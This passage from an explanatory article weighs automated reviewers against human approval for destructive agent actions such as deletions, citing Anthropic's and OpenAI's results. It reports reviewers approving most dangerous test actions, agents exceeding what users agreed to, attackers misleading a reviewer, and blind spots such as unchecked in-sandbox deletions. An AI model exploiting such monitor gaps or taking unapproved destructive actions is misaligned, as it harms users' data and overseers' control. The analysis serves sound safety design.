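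The independent test is the most relevant to deletions because it covers clean-up and maintenance jobs such as deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old files. The researchers wrote 128 requests in which the goal is clear but the exact targets, the reach or the risk may not be. Auto mode approved 115 of the 142 actions that it should have stopped. One important reason is that it doesn't review edits to files inside the project, which can also cause damage. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, judged which actions were dangerous, and people checked some of its judgments. A different judge might have classified some actions differently.

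The 81.0% miss rate was measured on hard cases with an earlier version of auto mode, so it shouldn't be read as the everyday rate. But the test did use requests like "clean up the unused disks".

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the shared history, and approval of one action doesn't cover similar ones later.

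If the developer has approved an exact list of disks, the reviewer knows what the approval covers and can concentrate on whether the list looks reasonable.

Neither company treats its reviewer as a guarantee. In OpenAI's tests, attackers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that the reviewer examines only requests to cross a boundary, so it doesn't check deletions inside the sandbox. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

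### Asking about every deletion or only about some

One argument for asking a person about every destructive call is that a deletion may be permanent. An automated reviewer that misses one dangerous action in six is not good enough when one mistake can end a business. A person may also know things that don't appear in any conversation, such as that a colleague detached the customer database this morning and will need it back. Mikhalev adds that an auditor will want the name of whoever approved a change to production, and a model can't take responsibility for it.

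People who favour fewer approvals can reply that few people review requests as carefully as this argument assumes. In Anthropic's study, people missed more than six out of seven dangerous commands, and they missed more as the number of prompts grew. If someone approves a deletion without reading the request, having their name in an audit log doesn't restore the data. And if the client requires approval for every temporary file, many developers will turn approvals off, leaving nobody to check changes to the production database.

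One proposal is to let policies and reviewers handle routine deletions, and show a person only the few plans that could do lasting damage, with enough detail to judge them. The objection is that the person never sees the harmful plans that the policies or reviewers wrongly approve. If a reviewer mistakes vol-03 for another leftover disk, the developer has no chance to correct the error.

Fewer prompts alone won't make people careful, either. Even early in a session, before they could get very used to the prompts, the testers in Anthropic's study refused only about 17% of commands that were clearly dangerous as written. Later in the session they refused 5%, so showing fewer prompts could at most raise the rate from 5% to about 17%. Any larger improvement has to come from a better preview or from people who have more at stake, and the study tested neither.

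Much of the disagreement is about which calls count as destructive. Asking for approval each time is impractical if the term covers every deleted file, but calls that delete something the company can't easily restore should be rare enough for a person to approve every one.

The calls still need sorting, and a fixed rule on the server is better placed to do this than a model because the server can look up the facts about each disk. If it can't find them, it should ask for approval. The rule will sometimes be wrong, but engineers can read, test and correct it before an agent encounters it, which is much harder to do with a model's judgement or a tired developer's attention.
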